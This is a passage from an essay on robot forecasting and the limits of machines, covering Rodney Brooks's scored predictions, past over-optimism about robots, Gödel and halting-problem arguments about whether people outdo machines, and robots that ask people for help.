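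The disagreement about humanoids is largely over touch. Brooks predicts that robot hands in ordinary use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, because companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to do the wrong thing. In Brooks's view, their training methods neglect forces and inertia, and so treat a robot like a character in a video game. If Brooks is right, more of the same data will not produce a robot that can help a frail person out of bed, whereas the optimists expect failure rates on such tasks to keep falling as the data grows. Brooks is less confident about the ultimate limits of today's learning methods than about the next ten years. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (2026) says that nobody knows how far these methods can go, and compares them to steam power, which transformed the world for two centuries before better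 technologies replaced it for new uses.

A robot also does not need humanlike hands to be useful. Brooks expects many successful robots to have wheels and simple grippers, each built for a particular kind of job, and thinks companies will keep calling them humanoids. His prediction is compatible with Tan's forecast if "robots in our daily lives" includes machines like these.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

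Optimists have often been wrong about when robots would arrive. *Did a philosopher kill WALL-E?* (Trinh, 2008) recounts that in the 1960s Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, assured the director Stanley Kubrick that robots like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would live among people by the end of the century. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year, but there were none at the end of 2020.

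Turing made a more precise forecast in 1950. He expected that in about 50 years an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of written conversation. This had not happened by 2000, but it had by 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that questioners took one language model for the human in 73% of such conversations, and so were right only 27% of the time.

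Pessimists have made a different kind of mistake, treating the limits of one method as the limits of machines. Hubert Dreyfus argued in the early 1970s that computers following rules would not understand ordinary language. Trinh illustrates this with two sentences: "Mary saw a puppy in the window. She wanted it." A child knows that "it" is the puppy, but writing rules for every such case proved hopeless. Dreyfus was right about those programs, but language models now resolve such pronouns easily without anyone writing the rules. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made a similar argument in 2004 about turning left across oncoming traffic, which driverless taxis now do every day.

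Brooks has kept the most careful record, publishing dozens of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and scoring them every year since. In January 2026 Brooks judged that they had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Brooks (2026) closed several more early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. One concerned a robot that carries a package from a van into a house and leaves it inside the front door. Brooks had predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025 and a working service no earlier than 2028. By July 2026 Brooks had not seen a plausible demonstration. Sidewalk robots that deliver food need one person to load them, another to unload them and a third to take over remotely when there is a problem.

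Most of these predictions have the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. Someone who said "no earlier than 2100" about everything would almost never have been wrong so far. Brooks's predictions that something will happen by a given date are a better test of pessimism, and some of those dates have proved too early. Brooks predicted regular weekly space-tourism flights by 2026, but both companies in that business have paused flights.

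Brooks's hardest prediction to score is that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that lets passengers choose where they are picked up and dropped off before 2032. Waymo's service already looks much like that. Brooks does not count it as truly driverless, because remote workers can give the cars instructions and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. But he does count Waymo-style services towards another prediction, that 50 large US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. By the same standard, the 2032 prediction was probably too pessimistic by several years.

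Winfield feared that over-promising would cause research funding to collapse, though he thought this might well not happen. Investors have instead put billions of dollars into humanoid robots. The gap in expectations remains, and in December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* found that many leaders of humanoid companies were trying to lower expectations.

Forecasters on both sides misjudged how long engineering takes, how quickly products spread, or whether somebody would find a better method, and none of these mistakes involved undecidability.

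### Do people escape the limit?

The halting theorem would be a reason to prefer people to robots only if it limited robots and not people. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing discussed what he called "the mathematical objection", that any question-answering machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, whereas the human mind has no such limit. He replied that people had asserted this about the human mind without proof. He added that someone who finds a question one machine gets wrong has outdone only that machine, and a cleverer machine may answer it correctly.

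Turing had made the related point in a 1947 lecture that mathematical theorems imply an intelligent machine cannot be infallible, but do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it sometimes makes mistakes. People make mistakes too, and nobody takes this as proof that they cannot think.

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in 1989, argued that people escape the limits on machines. They relied on a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. He showed how to construct, for any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check, a statement G that is true but can't be proved from those axioms. Lucas and Penrose argued that a person can see that G is true, and that therefore no machine that works from such axioms can match a human mathematician.

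The usual reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the axioms are consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the axioms are consistent, and nobody is in a position to know this for a system complicated enough to reproduce all of a person's mathematical reasoning. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) describes the core objection as the fact that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

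Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower result about an AI system that judges whether programs always finish, and may answer "don't know". The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. In the simplest case, where the system itself always finishes, they give it a version of the spoiler from the halting proof. This program loops forever if the system answers that the program finishes, and stops otherwise. That answer would be wrong, so an accurate system never gives it, and the program stops. People who trust the system can prove this in a few lines, but the system cannot give the right answer. Panigrahy and Sharan define a system as having human-level reasoning only if it can solve every problem that a person can provably solve, so an accurate, trusted system does not have it.

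As with any spoiler, another checker may succeed where this one fails. Here, a second AI system that trusts the first can give the same proof as the person. The proof also depends on the first system being accurate. If that system is unreliable and answers that the program finishes, the program loops forever and the person is wrong.

Mind Matters (2021) applies the trick to a person by imagining a sceptic who builds a program to do the opposite of whatever you conclude about it. If the program couldn't observe you, it would have to simulate your reasoning, which is possible only if a computer can simulate your mind. But a program that can see your answer needs no simulation. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorem about verifiers that test a robot uses the same trick, so it also covers human inspectors whose verdicts are consistent, whatever the nature of the human mind.

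It is still an open question whether a computer could in principle do everything a mind does. The philosopher William Rapaport points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that no argument that thought is uncomputable is generally accepted, as the halting theorem is.

### Choosing between a person and a robot

If human minds are computable, the theorem applies to people as much as to robots and gives no reason to prefer either. *Halting Problem Proves That Lethal Robots Cannot Correctly Decide To Kill Humans*, a 2014 post by KentuckyFC on the technology site Slashdot, drew this conclusion from the argument by Englert and colleagues about autonomous weapons. If the brain is a Turing machine, a human guard cannot always judge an engineer's software correctly either.

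If Lucas and Penrose are right that people can settle questions no program can, that would be a reason to employ people as mathematicians or software inspectors, but it would not make them better at driving when tired. Tired drivers do not crash because they are unable to prove something about arithmetic.

Commenters on the Slashdot post wanted to compare error rates instead. One asked whether a well-tested robot would be more likely to shoot a civilian than a frightened 18-year-old soldier who had not slept for two days. Another replied that civilians can guess how a nervous soldier will behave and keep their distance, whereas a robot might misidentify somebody on a quiet street without warning. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on how soldiers and robots behave in practice. Crash records now allow such a comparison between driverless taxis and human drivers, and the taxis have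 a lower rate of injuries.

Wilson's narrower point, that people know when to call for help, matters more in practice. Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015) similarly reported that most factory robots could not assess their own actions and so stopped production lines when they failed. But people are also unreliable judges of their own limits. In a 2018 American Automobile Association survey, 73% of US drivers rated themselves better than average. Robots can also learn to ask for help, as the calibrated method in *Robots That Ask For Help* showed.

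Asking for help can make a robot useful years before it can manage alone. IEEE Spectrum's *We need robots that are smart enough to ask for help* advises users to accept such requests, because fully autonomous robots would take a long time to arrive, be expensive and do only a few things. Each request takes up someone's time, however, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make a profit. If the dishwasher robot with 99% success per step noticed each failure and called its owner instead of trying again, it would call about 66 times a year, or seven times with 99.9% success. Many owners would accept seven calls a year, but some would rather empty the dishwasher themselves than take 66.
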